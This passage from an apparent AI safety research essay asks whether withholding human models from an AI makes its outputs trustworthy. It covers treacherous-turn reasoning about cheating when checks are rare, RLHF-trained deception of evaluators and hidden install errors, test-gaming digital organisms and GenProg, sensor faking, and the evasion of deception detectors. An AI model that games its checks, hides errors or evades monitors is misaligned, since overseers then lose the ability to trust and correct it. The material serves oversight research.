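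A manipulator that stayed effective after any change to the staff, their tests or their incentives would seem to need the same sort of knowledge about people. The theorem does not quite prove this, because it covers only tasks in which the decision leaves the relevant parts of the environment unchanged, such as classifying an image. A manipulator benefits by changing what a person believes or does. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such tasks, because the restriction mainly simplifies their proofs, but they have not proved that it does.

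The later paper *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents whose actions do change the environment. The environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and a probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities stay fixed over time, the agent can see the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of subgoals that it has to achieve in order, and the number of subgoals is the goal's depth. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is a relative failure rate.

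For n greater than 1, the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the true probability is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 steps, the estimate is at most 0.1 away from the truth. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the error can rise to about 0.14. In the proof, the agent chooses which of two incompatible subgoals to pursue. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so a series of these choices reveals the underlying probabilities. The proof uses only about n well-chosen goals. Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the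 environment with a low average error.

Richens and colleagues also prove a limit to this result. An agent concerned only with the immediate effect of its next action need not have learned the transition probabilities, even if it is optimal, and nobody could recover them from its choices. Those choices could still show which of two actions works better, but not how well either works. This limit matters for deception because much deception is equally short-range, such as a single misleading sentence that gets a reader to click a button.

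People also fit the theorem's assumptions badly. Their beliefs are hidden and change as they learn. An engineer who has caught a system cheating may never trust it again, so there may be no way back to the earlier state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the agent sees everything and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to reconstruct a model. This makes the result more relevant to human targets, but learning and lost trust remain a problem for an argument that assumes fixed probabilities and reversible states.

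The useful form for premise 3 is the contrapositive. If an accurate model of how people respond cannot be recovered from a system's choices, then the system does worse than the stated bound on at least one goal that the theorem covers. This supports the view that a system without a human model cannot manipulate people competently across many goals and situations, though people satisfy the theorem's assumptions only roughly. It does not follow that the system fails at most goals, or at any particular one. A system that had learned one reliable trick and nothing else about people would be consistent with every theorem described above.

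### Ten judges

An example shows how well a fixed trick works. Suppose ten judges inspect designs for flaws. Each judge overlooks exactly one kind of flaw, and no two judges overlook the same kind. A system submits a flawed design to one judge, drawn at random, and chooses which kind of flaw it contains.

A system that always uses the same flaw fools one judge in ten. A system that can identify each judge's blind spot fools all ten. Knowing all ten flaws is no help by itself: if the system has no idea who is judging, any choice works a tenth of the time. What matters is being able to match the flaw to the judge. If b is the judge's blind spot and y is whatever the system can observe about the judge, the best achievable success rate is

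Σ_y max_b P(b, y).

This equals 1/10 when y reveals nothing, 1/2 when y narrows the possibilities to two judges, and 1 when y identifies the judge. Anyone could also extract the second system's knowledge by showing it each judge in turn and recording which flaw it picks. The complete table of judges and blind spots would be a human model by any reasonable definition, even though the task takes only one step.

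The tenfold gap is the best case for the graded claim because it assumes that the judges have no blind spots in common. If seven of the ten trained at the same institution and all overlook slow overheating, a fixed trick that exploits this fools seven, and perfect knowledge of the judges adds only the remaining three. Real engineers often share training, software and test procedures, so their blind spots probably overlap substantially. A developer who wants to rely on a system's ignorance of its reviewers therefore has a reason to choose reviewers with different backgrounds.

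Repeated attempts also weaken the protection. If the same judge will review any number of submissions and rejection carries no penalty, a system with a list of all ten flaws can try them in turn. It is certain to succeed within ten attempts and needs 5.5 on average. A system that records which flaw worked on which judge will gradually build the table on its own, and premise 2 then fails.

The judges could do better by working together. If all ten inspect the same design and any one of them can reject it, nine will see any single flaw. This protection comes from the variety of the judges, so neither system gets the flawed design through, even if it learns everything about them.

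### Agents in general

A system might know game theory and decision theory very well but nothing about human beings. In the audience discussion after the 2021 conversation between Garrabrant and Shah, a participant called Gurkenglas asked whether such a system counts as modelling humans. Gurkenglas said that thinking about agents in general might not count, and that it might be enough for work on AI safety. But a system that understood agents could perhaps attack whoever was running it, as an agent, without knowing that they were human.

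Poker shows that general reasoning can produce deception. Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot. The first player holds a hand that is certain to win or certain to lose, with equal probability, and only the first player knows which. The first player can bet another 100 chips, and the second can then match the bet or fold. If the first player bets only with winning hands, the second should always fold to a bet, and the first wins the pot half the time, for an average of 50 chips. If the first player also bets with half of the losing hands, the average is 75 chips, whether the second player always folds, always matches the bet, or mixes the two.

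The first player can work this out from the rules alone. The 75 chips are guaranteed against any opponent, human or not, even one who knows exactly how often the first player bluffs, because that opponent still can't tell whether a given bet is a bluff. Knowing the particular opponent can increase the gain. Against someone who always folds, the first player can bluff with every losing hand and average 100 chips. So in this game, half of the possible gain from bluffing requires no model of humans. Shkolnikov points out that machines were bluffing for advantage long before modern language models, and that old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers.

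Poker players know the rules, however, while a science-only AI would have to infer the rules of its own situation. It could infer some of them through general reasoning. It might conclude that something chose its training problems, that this overseer may have different goals, and that an overseer with limited resources cannot check everything. If it gains g from undetected cheating and loses L when caught, it could then calculate that it expects to gain by cheating whenever the chance of a check is below g / (g + L). When the loss is nine times the gain, the threshold is 10%. A system that follows this rule behaves well under close watch and cheats when checks become rare. This is the pattern of a treacherous turn, and the calculation does not refer to human psychology.

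Carrying out the plan would be harder. The system would need to estimate how often its overseers check, what they can see and what they would find suspicious. It could not derive these facts from game theory. In the example of the judges, a system that understood agents in general could infer that blind spots probably exist and that exploiting one would help, but it would still choose the right flaw only 10% of the time. It could also work out that identifying the judge would raise that to 100%. General knowledge of agents would therefore give a misaligned system a strong reason to look for the information its developers had withheld.

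Garrabrant's main concern was that such reasoning might be convergent, meaning that any system would have to develop it to do something very powerful. He suspected that some parts of agency are convergent and others are not, but he could not say which. He suggested that a system might only need to decide how to direct its own cognitive resources, which is a little like being an agent but need not involve reasoning about itself. He thought that many safety plans are doomed if certain parts of agency turn out to be convergent.

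Shah broadly agreed, and his advice to exclude such reasoning follows from the poker example. But a science-only AI that followed this advice would lose more than game theory and decision theory. Cryptographers define security by what an adversary cannot do, so a system that learns cryptography learns to reason about an opponent with limited information and resources. Evolutionary biology has a similar problem, since explaining the stick insect's shape requires mentioning a predator that can mistake the insect for a twig.

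## What human approval proves when the system does not know its judges

A developer who cannot inspect a system's reasoning often has to judge it by whether people approve of its output. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this approval is better evidence of quality when the system has no human model. In the transit example from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a team has built an AGI but is not sure it has solved all the safety problems. The team runs the system in a sandbox on data from an invented city, then on data from much stranger cities to see whether the results hold up. Each time, the system returns a sensible-looking transit network, with metrics and arguments in its favour. The team must decide whether to use the system on the real city and build what it proposes.

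Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend heavily on whether the system models people. If it does, its design will probably suit the city in many ways and suit the reviewers' tastes in many others. The reviewers cannot notice where the design suits their tastes but not the city, because their own judgement is the only measure they have. A bad design that looks good may also be easier to produce than a good one. They compare this to an exam. A student's score reflects knowledge of the material if the student studied it, but a student who studied past papers may only have become good at passing exams.

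The team needs what is called an independent audit. When a system models people, its outputs share more information with the human judgement that checks them, so the check is less independent. Some of this shared information is harmless, since competent reviewers tend to approve of good designs. The problem is a design that wins approval for reasons other than its quality.

### How much a pass is worth

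Bayes' rule gives the probability that a design is good once it has passed the audit:

P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) · P(good) / [P(pass | good) · P(good) + P(pass | bad) · P(bad)].

Suppose, for illustration, that one design in five is good, good designs pass 90% of the time, and bad designs pass 10% of the time. Out of 100 designs, 18 of the 20 good ones and 8 of the 80 bad ones would pass. A design that passes therefore has an 18 in 26 chance of being good, or about 69%.

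If the system models the auditor and this raises the pass rate of bad designs to 60%, the same 18 good designs pass, but so do 48 bad ones. The probability that an approved design is good falls to 18/66, or 27%. It would be 20% without any audit, so the team now learns very little from the audit. The system also looks more successful, because 66 of its designs pass instead of 26. A team that compared the two systems by approval rate would therefore choose the one whose approved designs are less likely to be good.

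The calculation assumes that a human model does not improve the designs. That is doubtful for a transit network, which has to suit its riders. If bad designs pass 60% of the time, the system would have to produce good designs 60% of the time, instead of 20%, for a pass to mean a 69% chance of a good design again. An improvement that large is possible on some tasks. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument is about how far to trust a pass, and a developer could accept it and still expect better networks from the system that models passengers.

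The 10% figure also depends on the reviewers. If they are careless enough to pass 60% of bad designs from any source, a design that passes has a 27% chance of being good, even when the system knows nothing about the reviewers.

### Selection during training and after it

So far the pass rate of bad designs has stayed fixed unless the system learned about its auditor. Selection by people can also raise this rate, even if the system learns nothing about them. This selection takes two forms. In-loop selection shapes the system during training, for example when people's ratings serve as the reward. In outer-loop selection, developers decide which finished systems or outputs to keep, debug or discard.

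Kumar and Garrabrant accept that outer-loop selection remains even without human models. If the transit team finds a flaw in the sandbox, it will probably reject the design, debug the system and try again, which favours systems whose flaws the audit misses. They consider this pressure weaker than in-loop selection because it acts less often.

Weak pressure can still add up. Suppose the system can produce only bad designs, and each has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that the reviewers reject ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that a bad design gets through within ten rounds of rejection and redesign is about 65%. After 22 rounds, it is about 90%.

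If a team doesn't know how capable its system is, a design that passes after many rejections is less likely to be good than one that passes on the first attempt, because each rejection is evidence that the system can't produce good designs. The rejections make no difference if the team knows that one in five designs is good and that each design is independent of the others. The first design to pass is then good with probability 69%, whether it is the first attempt or the fortieth. But suppose the team starts out thinking that the system is equally likely to produce good designs one time in five or never. A design that passes on the first attempt has a 50% chance of being good. After ten rejections, the probability that the system can produce good designs at all falls to about 12%, and a design that passes on the eleventh attempt has only a 19% chance of being good.

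Debugging a design is worse than generating a new one, because each revision keeps part of the previous design. Engineers repair the flaws they notice and leave the ones they don't, so over many rounds the remaining flaws are increasingly the kinds they overlook. The share of bad designs that pass could then climb from 10% towards 60%, even if the system has no model of humans. A team can limit this by keeping some checks in reserve and never using their results to guide repairs.

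However, training and checking are not always clearly separate. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against treating them as if they were, since ordinary training objectives already correlate with many of the things developers later test for. The developers of a science-only AI would bring some human judgement into the process before any audit began, by choosing its training problems and deciding when its answers were good enough to stop training.

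### The hand in front of the camera

Human feedback can shape a system much more strongly when it is part of the training loop than when people only judge finished designs. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so ten rounds of accepting or rejecting finished designs carry at most ten bits, apart from whatever the engineers learn while debugging. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 bits of human feedback.

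OpenAI developed the method with DeepMind. The robot begins by moving at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. As in the GPT-2 experiment, a reward function fitted to these choices then guides the training. The backflip took less than an hour of the evaluator's time and about 70 hours of simulated practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of an agent's interactions with its environment; the fitted reward function scored the rest.

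In one task, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators judged depth badly from the video, so they rewarded this. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

The policy, which chose the hand's movements, probably had no representation of a camera or a viewer. It needed only to learn which positions earned a high reward. But the training set-up did contain a human model in the broad sense. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* explains that the agent learned from a separate neural network, the reward predictor. This network predicted what people would approve of, and the developers could have removed it after training. Inspecting the policy alone might then have revealed nothing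 about people, even though the policy learned the false grasp only because of what people had failed to see. A developer who wants to rule out this kind of deception therefore has to examine how the system was trained as well as what it contains.

Leaving the reward predictor out of a science-only AI would not be enough if people still did the selecting themselves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs, robots and images on computers. One concerns Picbreeder, a website where users breed images by choosing which ones become the parents of the next generation. Mathematical functions generate the images, and random mutations alter the functions. Kenneth Stanley, one of the site's developers, was breeding pictures from one that resembled an alien face when he noticed that the eyes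 had moved down and now looked like wheels. He soon had a recognisable picture of a car. Nobody was deceived, but Stanley's choices were enough to make the pictures match something people recognise, without a reward predictor.

### Organisms that played dead

Another account in the collection involves no human judgement during selection. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. He wanted to see how they adapted to a high mutation rate, separately from ordinary improvements in replication speed. So he paused the system at every mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

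Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. They had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so the test never measured their real speed. He then randomized the test inputs to match the normal environment, which helped but did not stop the rise. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of getting through the test, and could replicate faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

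This behaviour looks like a treacherous turn, since the organisms were slow under test and fast outside it, yet they had no representation of Ofria, of a test or of a future in which nobody was checking. It is a weaker example of deceiving a person, because they got past an automatic filter and Ofria could see the population speeding up. If he had looked only at the test results, he would have believed the filter was working. Ofria was also in the same position as the transit team, because he closed the gap he had found and the population then evolved a way round the new test.

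### Judges who see only part of the situation

The robot hand succeeded because its evaluators saw a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of such cases for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the kind of training used for the robot hand and OpenAI's GPT-2 experiment. In this theory, a judge sees some of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever seems to have gone better.

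For a sequence of events s, let G(s) be its true value and G_obs(s) the value that the judge expects from what is visible. The judge's overestimation error E⁺ is max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error E⁻ is max(0, G − G_obs). Let J be the average true value that a policy achieves and J_obs the average value it appears to achieve. Averaging the errors in the same way gives

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻.

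Ordinary RLHF treats the judge as seeing everything, so it favours the policy with the highest J_obs. Suppose this policy is not truly optimal, and compare it with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would not have chosen. The RLHF policy appears better but is actually worse, so its J_obs − J is larger. By the equation, its E⁺ must be larger, its E⁻ must be smaller, or both. Lang and colleagues call a larger E⁺ deceptive inflation, because the judge overestimates the policy more. They call a smaller E⁻ overjustification, because the policy sacrifices real value to avoid being underrated. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step. They prove that at least one of the two must occur whenever what happens fully determines what the judge sees.

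Lang and colleagues' main example is a software agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for running calculations on graphics chips. The judge sees only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed CUDA installation produces the same log as no attempt at all. A judge who rarely suspects suppression will usually assume the agent made no attempt, and training then favours an agent that hides its errors. In a test with a simulated judge, the learned policy switched between hiding errors and installing openly exactly where the theory predicted.

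The policy in this theory is only a rule that maps situations to actions, and the proof assumes nothing about its knowledge of people. A better-informed judge does help. Lang and colleagues note that if the judge knew exactly which policy was at work and reasoned perfectly about its environment, the apparent and true values would agree on average. When they built the judge's beliefs into training, this produced the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors, because the judge's choices did not contain enough information to rule that out. This repair needs an explicit model of what the judge believes, which the developer of a science-only AI hoped to avoid.

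Missing information in a system's log does not necessarily mean that the system has bad goals. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that an assistant that shares the human's goals exactly can still have reason to take an action that shows the human less than an otherwise equivalent action would. For instance, if a person makes more mistakes when given complete information, withholding some of it may lead to a better decision. But a system with no model of humans could not withhold a reading for that reason on purpose, so its operators would have one fewer innocent explanation for a gap in its log.

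### Language models and their evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment with human judges. The researchers trained small language models on two tasks and asked people to judge the answers before and after RLHF. In the first task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote programs to solve difficult problems.

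For the reading task, 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per answer. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task, did not tell evaluators which version of the model had produced an answer, and paid more for correct judgements.

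After RLHF, the evaluators approved of the models' output more often, by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points on the reading task and 14.3 points on programming. The models' true accuracy barely improved. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accept, rose sharply:

| Task and training reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward fitted to judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
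| Reading, reward fitted to general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If we replace the invented pass rates for bad designs in the earlier calculation with the programming rates and change nothing else, the probability that an approved design is good falls from 43% to 32%. This drop is smaller than the one from 69% to 27%, partly because the evaluators already accepted many wrong programs before RLHF.

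Wen and colleagues automated the programming reward but designed it to resemble human evaluation. Evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two simplest of the tests supplied with its problem, out of an average of 34. After this training, some incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the evaluators had to rely more on testing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler possibility is that it learned to write programs that handle easy inputs, and such programs pass most easy tests, whoever writes them.

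Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar probe had been nearly perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, the probe did little better than guessing. This would make sense if selection had produced the misleading programs without any internal plan to mislead, though the probe may have been measuring the wrong thing.

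Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise serious doubts about the reading task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so the models could not check an answer against the text. The training code also cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of examples contained too little information to answer the question. In a rerun of the original set-up, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

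Chandna and colleagues then reran the experiment in the setting based on general chatbot preferences, using a newer model, full passages and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the reward climb while accuracy fell. When they removed the text again, as in the original code, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the earlier pattern did not return. The missing text alone therefore cannot explain the original result. They had too little computing power to find out which other change mattered and did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

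The programming result has had less scrutiny. Chandna and colleagues found that the code also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, and that a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense programs. They did not rerun that training. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

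The flawed set-up is still informative about a science-only AI. A reward model that never receives the passage has only part of the information it needs to judge an answer, as in Lang and colleagues' theory. It cannot reward correctness, so it rewards arguments that sound right. A laboratory would create the same conditions if its chemists rated protein designs from a written summary without testing the proteins.

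### What the experiments can show

The systems in these experiments differ greatly in what they knew about people.

| System | What selected its behaviour | Knowledge of people inside it | Who or what it misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand (OpenAI) | A predictor of human approval | Probably none | Human evaluators |
| Digital organisms (Lehman and colleagues) | An automatic test | None | The test |
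| Software installer (Lang and colleagues) | A simulated judge's choices | None | The simulated judge |
| Language models (Wen and colleagues) | Predictors of approval, or two simple tests | A great deal, from human-written text | Human evaluators |

The robot hand and the organisms show that selection can produce misleading behaviour in a system that represents nobody's beliefs. This counts against the strong claim if that claim covers functional deception. The hand misled real people, but its training included a human model, while the organisms had no human model anywhere but misled only a test. Selection could probably still produce a system that misleads people without any human model, since Picbreeder shows that people can do the selecting directly.

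None of the experiments tests the graded claim, which would require comparing two systems that differ in their knowledge of people but have the same task, reviewers and selection. Wen and colleagues came closest to the reverse comparison, in which selection differs and knowledge stays the same. They compared each language model with itself before and after RLHF, which changed the selection a lot but had little effect on the model's knowledge of people, most of which came from earlier training on human text. The rise in false positives suggests that selection adds to whatever a model's knowledge already contributes, but it does not show how much smaller the rise would have been in a model that had never read human text.

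Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a language model that could serve as the knowledgeable half of such a comparison. It exploits known biases of reward models and hides this. But its developers trained it to do so, which again mixes the effects of knowledge and selection. A cleaner experiment would give the same reviewers circuits from two AI circuit designers, one trained only on circuits and the other also on engineers' reports. The two designers would probably also differ in skill. Wen and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by calculating false positive rates only on questions that both versions of a model had got wrong, and an experimenter could do the same with pairs of faulty circuits.

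### Proofs and measurements as judges

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that some existing safety techniques might work without human models if an independent, purely algorithmic system replaced human feedback. Wen and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they trained their models on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, accuracy improved, and wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. For programs, correctness meant passing all the supplied tests, which a machine can check.

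Formal proofs provide an even stronger check. A proof checker accepts a derivation only if every step follows from fixed rules, so unless the checker has bugs, a wrong proof gains no advantage by looking convincing. If such a check passed only 0.1% of bad designs and the other illustrative numbers stayed the same, a design that passed would have a 99.6% chance of being good. A system that produced only bad designs would have about a 1% chance of getting one through in ten attempts.

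A proof checker verifies only the statement that somebody asked it to check. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty code by evolving fixes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. A proof checker would also have accepted a proof that this program's output is always in order, and the proof would have been valid. The researchers had forgotten to require that the output contain the numbers from the input. People have to notice such omissions, and a system can exploit them without knowing that people exist.

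In another GenProg experiment, a program scored well if its output matched a set of target files. One evolved program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and to all its competitors. This kind of failure is less likely when the system cannot change anything the machine judge relies on.

Physical measurement has the advantage that persuasive paperwork does not affect the result, but an accurate measurement can still mislead people about how far it generalises. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell two signal frequencies apart, and after 5,000 generations it did so perfectly. But it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and depended on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. Simulated measurements are even easier to exploit. When Robert Feldt evolved a controller to brake landing aircraft, the best-scoring solutions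 produced forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero.

A system that can reach the instruments could tamper with them, which is a different problem. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the alignment research organisation ARC, considers this case. Sensor readings normally agree because they reflect the same world, but they can also agree because somebody has faked them. Faking them convincingly depends largely on physics. A false temperature curve has to be consistent with the power supply, the materials and the time elapsed, and a science-only AI would be unusually well equipped to get those details right. If its goal depended on the readings, it could falsify them without any model of the people who read them. Those people would end up with false beliefs, even though the system never intended to deceive anyone. A protein-design system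 that only outputs sequences has no access to the laboratory's instruments, so measurement is a much safer way to judge its work.

Measurement also covers only what somebody decides to measure. Suppose a test catches every flaw within its scope, but 10% of bad designs have flaws only outside it. Those designs pass, and with the earlier numbers a pass again means a 69% chance of a good design. Repeating the test doesn't help, and training against it makes things worse, because the bad designs that survive are the ones with flaws the test can't detect. The voltage regulator that overheats after a thousand hours would pass any number of accurate 500-hour tests.

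## Whether the absence of human models can be checked and kept

Premise 1 is that the system has no model of humans after training, and premise 2 is that it does not acquire one later. A developer who relies on these premises needs a way to check the first and enforce the second.

By 2021, Garrabrant had come to think that the strongest reason to avoid human models was that it would make a system easier to check. His essay with Kumar had described human modelling as close to manipulation because a small mistake could turn one into the other. In the conversation with Shah, he said he now meant that inspectors would find it hard to tell the two apart. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to distinguish a very capable system thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that reasons about people to manipulate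 them from one that reasons about people to do its job.

The second distinction is harder because both systems need much the same predictions. To get an engineer to notice a flaw, an assistant has to predict what the engineer will read first, what will seem routine and what will raise a question. An assistant hiding the flaw has to predict the same things and differs only in how it uses the predictions.

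This supports a total ban on human models over a partial one. Under a total ban, an inspector who finds any reasoning about people can stop the system. A partial ban might allow a transit planner to model passengers but not reviewers, so the inspector would have to sort permitted reasoning about people from forbidden reasoning. Suppose an inspection tool examines a million steps of reasoning. Under a total ban, 100 steps concern people, and the tool catches 99 of them while raising false alarms on 0.1% of the rest. The inspector gets about 1,100 alarms, which could be checked by hand. Under a partial ban, 100,000 steps legitimately concern people and another 100 are manipulative. If the tool catches 60 of the manipulative steps but also flags 40% of the legitimate ones, the inspector gets about 40,000 false alarms and still misses 40 manipulative steps.

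Kumar and Garrabrant had already suggested that developers should decide early on either to model humans very well or not to model them at all. Shah was much more optimistic about inspection than Garrabrant was, but he agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task is close to manipulation.

A total ban is therefore easier to check in that transparency tools need to recognise only what a system is thinking about, not why. But the tools also have to cover the whole system, which is harder, since a human model in any unexamined part would defeat the ban.

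### What inspection tools can do

Researchers can already detect subject matter fairly well. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained a small classifier to find medical passages in a large collection of web text. To label sample documents for training it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. Another language model described each feature, and the researchers labelled the documents using the about 600 features that concerned medicine.

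On web documents, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89, which combines the share of medical words it finds with the share of its flags that are correct. If the two shares were equal, it would miss about 11 of every 100 medical words, and about 11 of every 100 flags would be wrong. That is accurate enough to help clean data, but not to show that a topic is completely absent.

Rathi and Radford also used probes on the internal activity of models trained on text with the medical content removed. The probes distinguished medical words from other words almost as well as probes on an ordinary model did, and the gap was smaller in larger models. But they did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the filtered models were mostly separating material they had trained on from material they hadn't.

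For a science-only AI, this suggests that inspectors could notice when unfamiliar material about people enters the system, even if they couldn't tell what kind it was. Noticing it is enough to enforce a total ban. The result supports Garrabrant's pessimism about partial bans less strongly, because telling kinds of material apart failed in models that knew almost nothing about medicine. A system that knew a great deal about people might represent honest reasoning quite differently from manipulative reasoning.

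Tools for detecting deception directly have had mixed results. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on their RLHF model. A February 2026 summary in *All Publications*, a list kept by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that models trained against deception detectors can learn to evade them by changing their internal representations or by justifying deceptive text. The summary also reports that a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model can suppress both.

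Hubinger doubts that inspection after training would catch a deceptive system that was actively trying to trick the inspection tools. A system without a human model is easier to inspect in this respect because it has no model of its inspectors, but this advantage lasts only as long as it doesn't learn about them. If it has, a clean result is weaker evidence, so inspections are most reliable early in training and at short intervals.

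### Measuring absence

In the 2021 conversation, Shah proposed rating the amount of human modelling from 0 to 10, because he thought people say too many wrong things when they treat it as either present or absent. It is difficult to find a scale that somebody could measure.

Kumar and Garrabrant's essay uses mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This measure works well for facts that vary. In the example of the ten judges, the judge is drawn at random, so the system's uncertainty about the judge's blind spot is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. An observation that narrows the possibilities to two leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so it provides about 2.3 bits of information about the judge.

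Facts about humanity as a whole do not vary in this way, because there is only one humanity. If these facts can take only their actual values, there is no uncertainty to reduce, and the mutual information is zero even for a system trained on every psychology textbook. If the calculation also includes other ways humans could have been, it needs a probability for each, and there is no obvious way to choose these probabilities. Nobody can estimate the mutual information by experiment either, because that would require repeating the entire training process in many worlds whose inhabitants think differently and comparing the resulting systems.

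A developer could run a small version of this experiment for facts that are easy to change. For example, a company could train eight circuit-design networks, each on records from a different invented factory, and vary the length of the inspection test from factory to factory. If an analyst can always tell from a finished network which factory its records came from, the network contains 3 bits of information about the test. The experiment would not measure information about anything the factories share, such as a tendency among engineers to trust tidy documentation.

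Garrabrant later said he had not meant mutual information to be the actual test. In the discussion after the conversation, Donald Hobson suggested measuring mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts, so that a system would not count as modelling humans merely because the physics it models also applies to them. Garrabrant thought the right concept might be something like "logical mutual information", which nobody has yet defined.

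A comment on Christiano's 2021 essay about hiding information describes another approach, in which the developer trains a second system, an adversary, to extract facts about humans from the first system's internal states. Training penalises the first system whenever the adversary succeeds, so in principle the first system ends up with nothing for the adversary to find.

This works only if the adversary can't already answer the questions. Suppose they are yes-or-no questions about human behaviour. An adversary that starts out guessing gets 50% right, and a rise to 80% when it can read the first system's states would reveal that those states contain information about people. But the adversary has to learn what the questions mean and what counts as a right answer. If it learns this by training on facts about humans, it might reach 95% without reading the first system at all, and its score would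 no longer depend on the information in that system. The developer could limit the adversary's training time or computing power to stop it learning the facts, but a first system with more resources could then store a lot of information about humans in a form the adversary cannot decode. The evasion of deception detectors that FAR.AI describes is a small-scale example of the same problem.

Rathi and Radford use a cruder measure that doesn't require looking inside the system. They estimate how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts medical text as badly as the filtered one. For their largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), removing individual medical words and phrases gave a ratio of about 1/7,000 of the computing power used for the filtered model. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, with a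 ratio of about 1/30. A developer could rate a science-only AI in the same way by how badly it predicts people's choices. However, the ratio is based on average performance, and a system could do very badly on average while knowing the one fact it needs, such as that reviewers rarely repeat a test that found no problems.

### What a ban would require

Yudkowsky's entry on Arbital lists what developers might need in order to stop a self-modifying AI from modelling minds outside an approved class:

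- A test that certifies that a computation is not a person. It would have to cover every hypothesis the AI could consider, have no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to work.
- A similar test for every subprogram the AI might run and every change it might make to itself.
- A class of human models that are clearly not conscious, and a reliable way to notice every attempt to model a human or anything that humans have partly affected.
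- A way to notice attempts to model a distant civilisation, and to stop them or remove the incentive for them.
- A way to keep these restrictions stable when the AI reasons about itself and changes itself.

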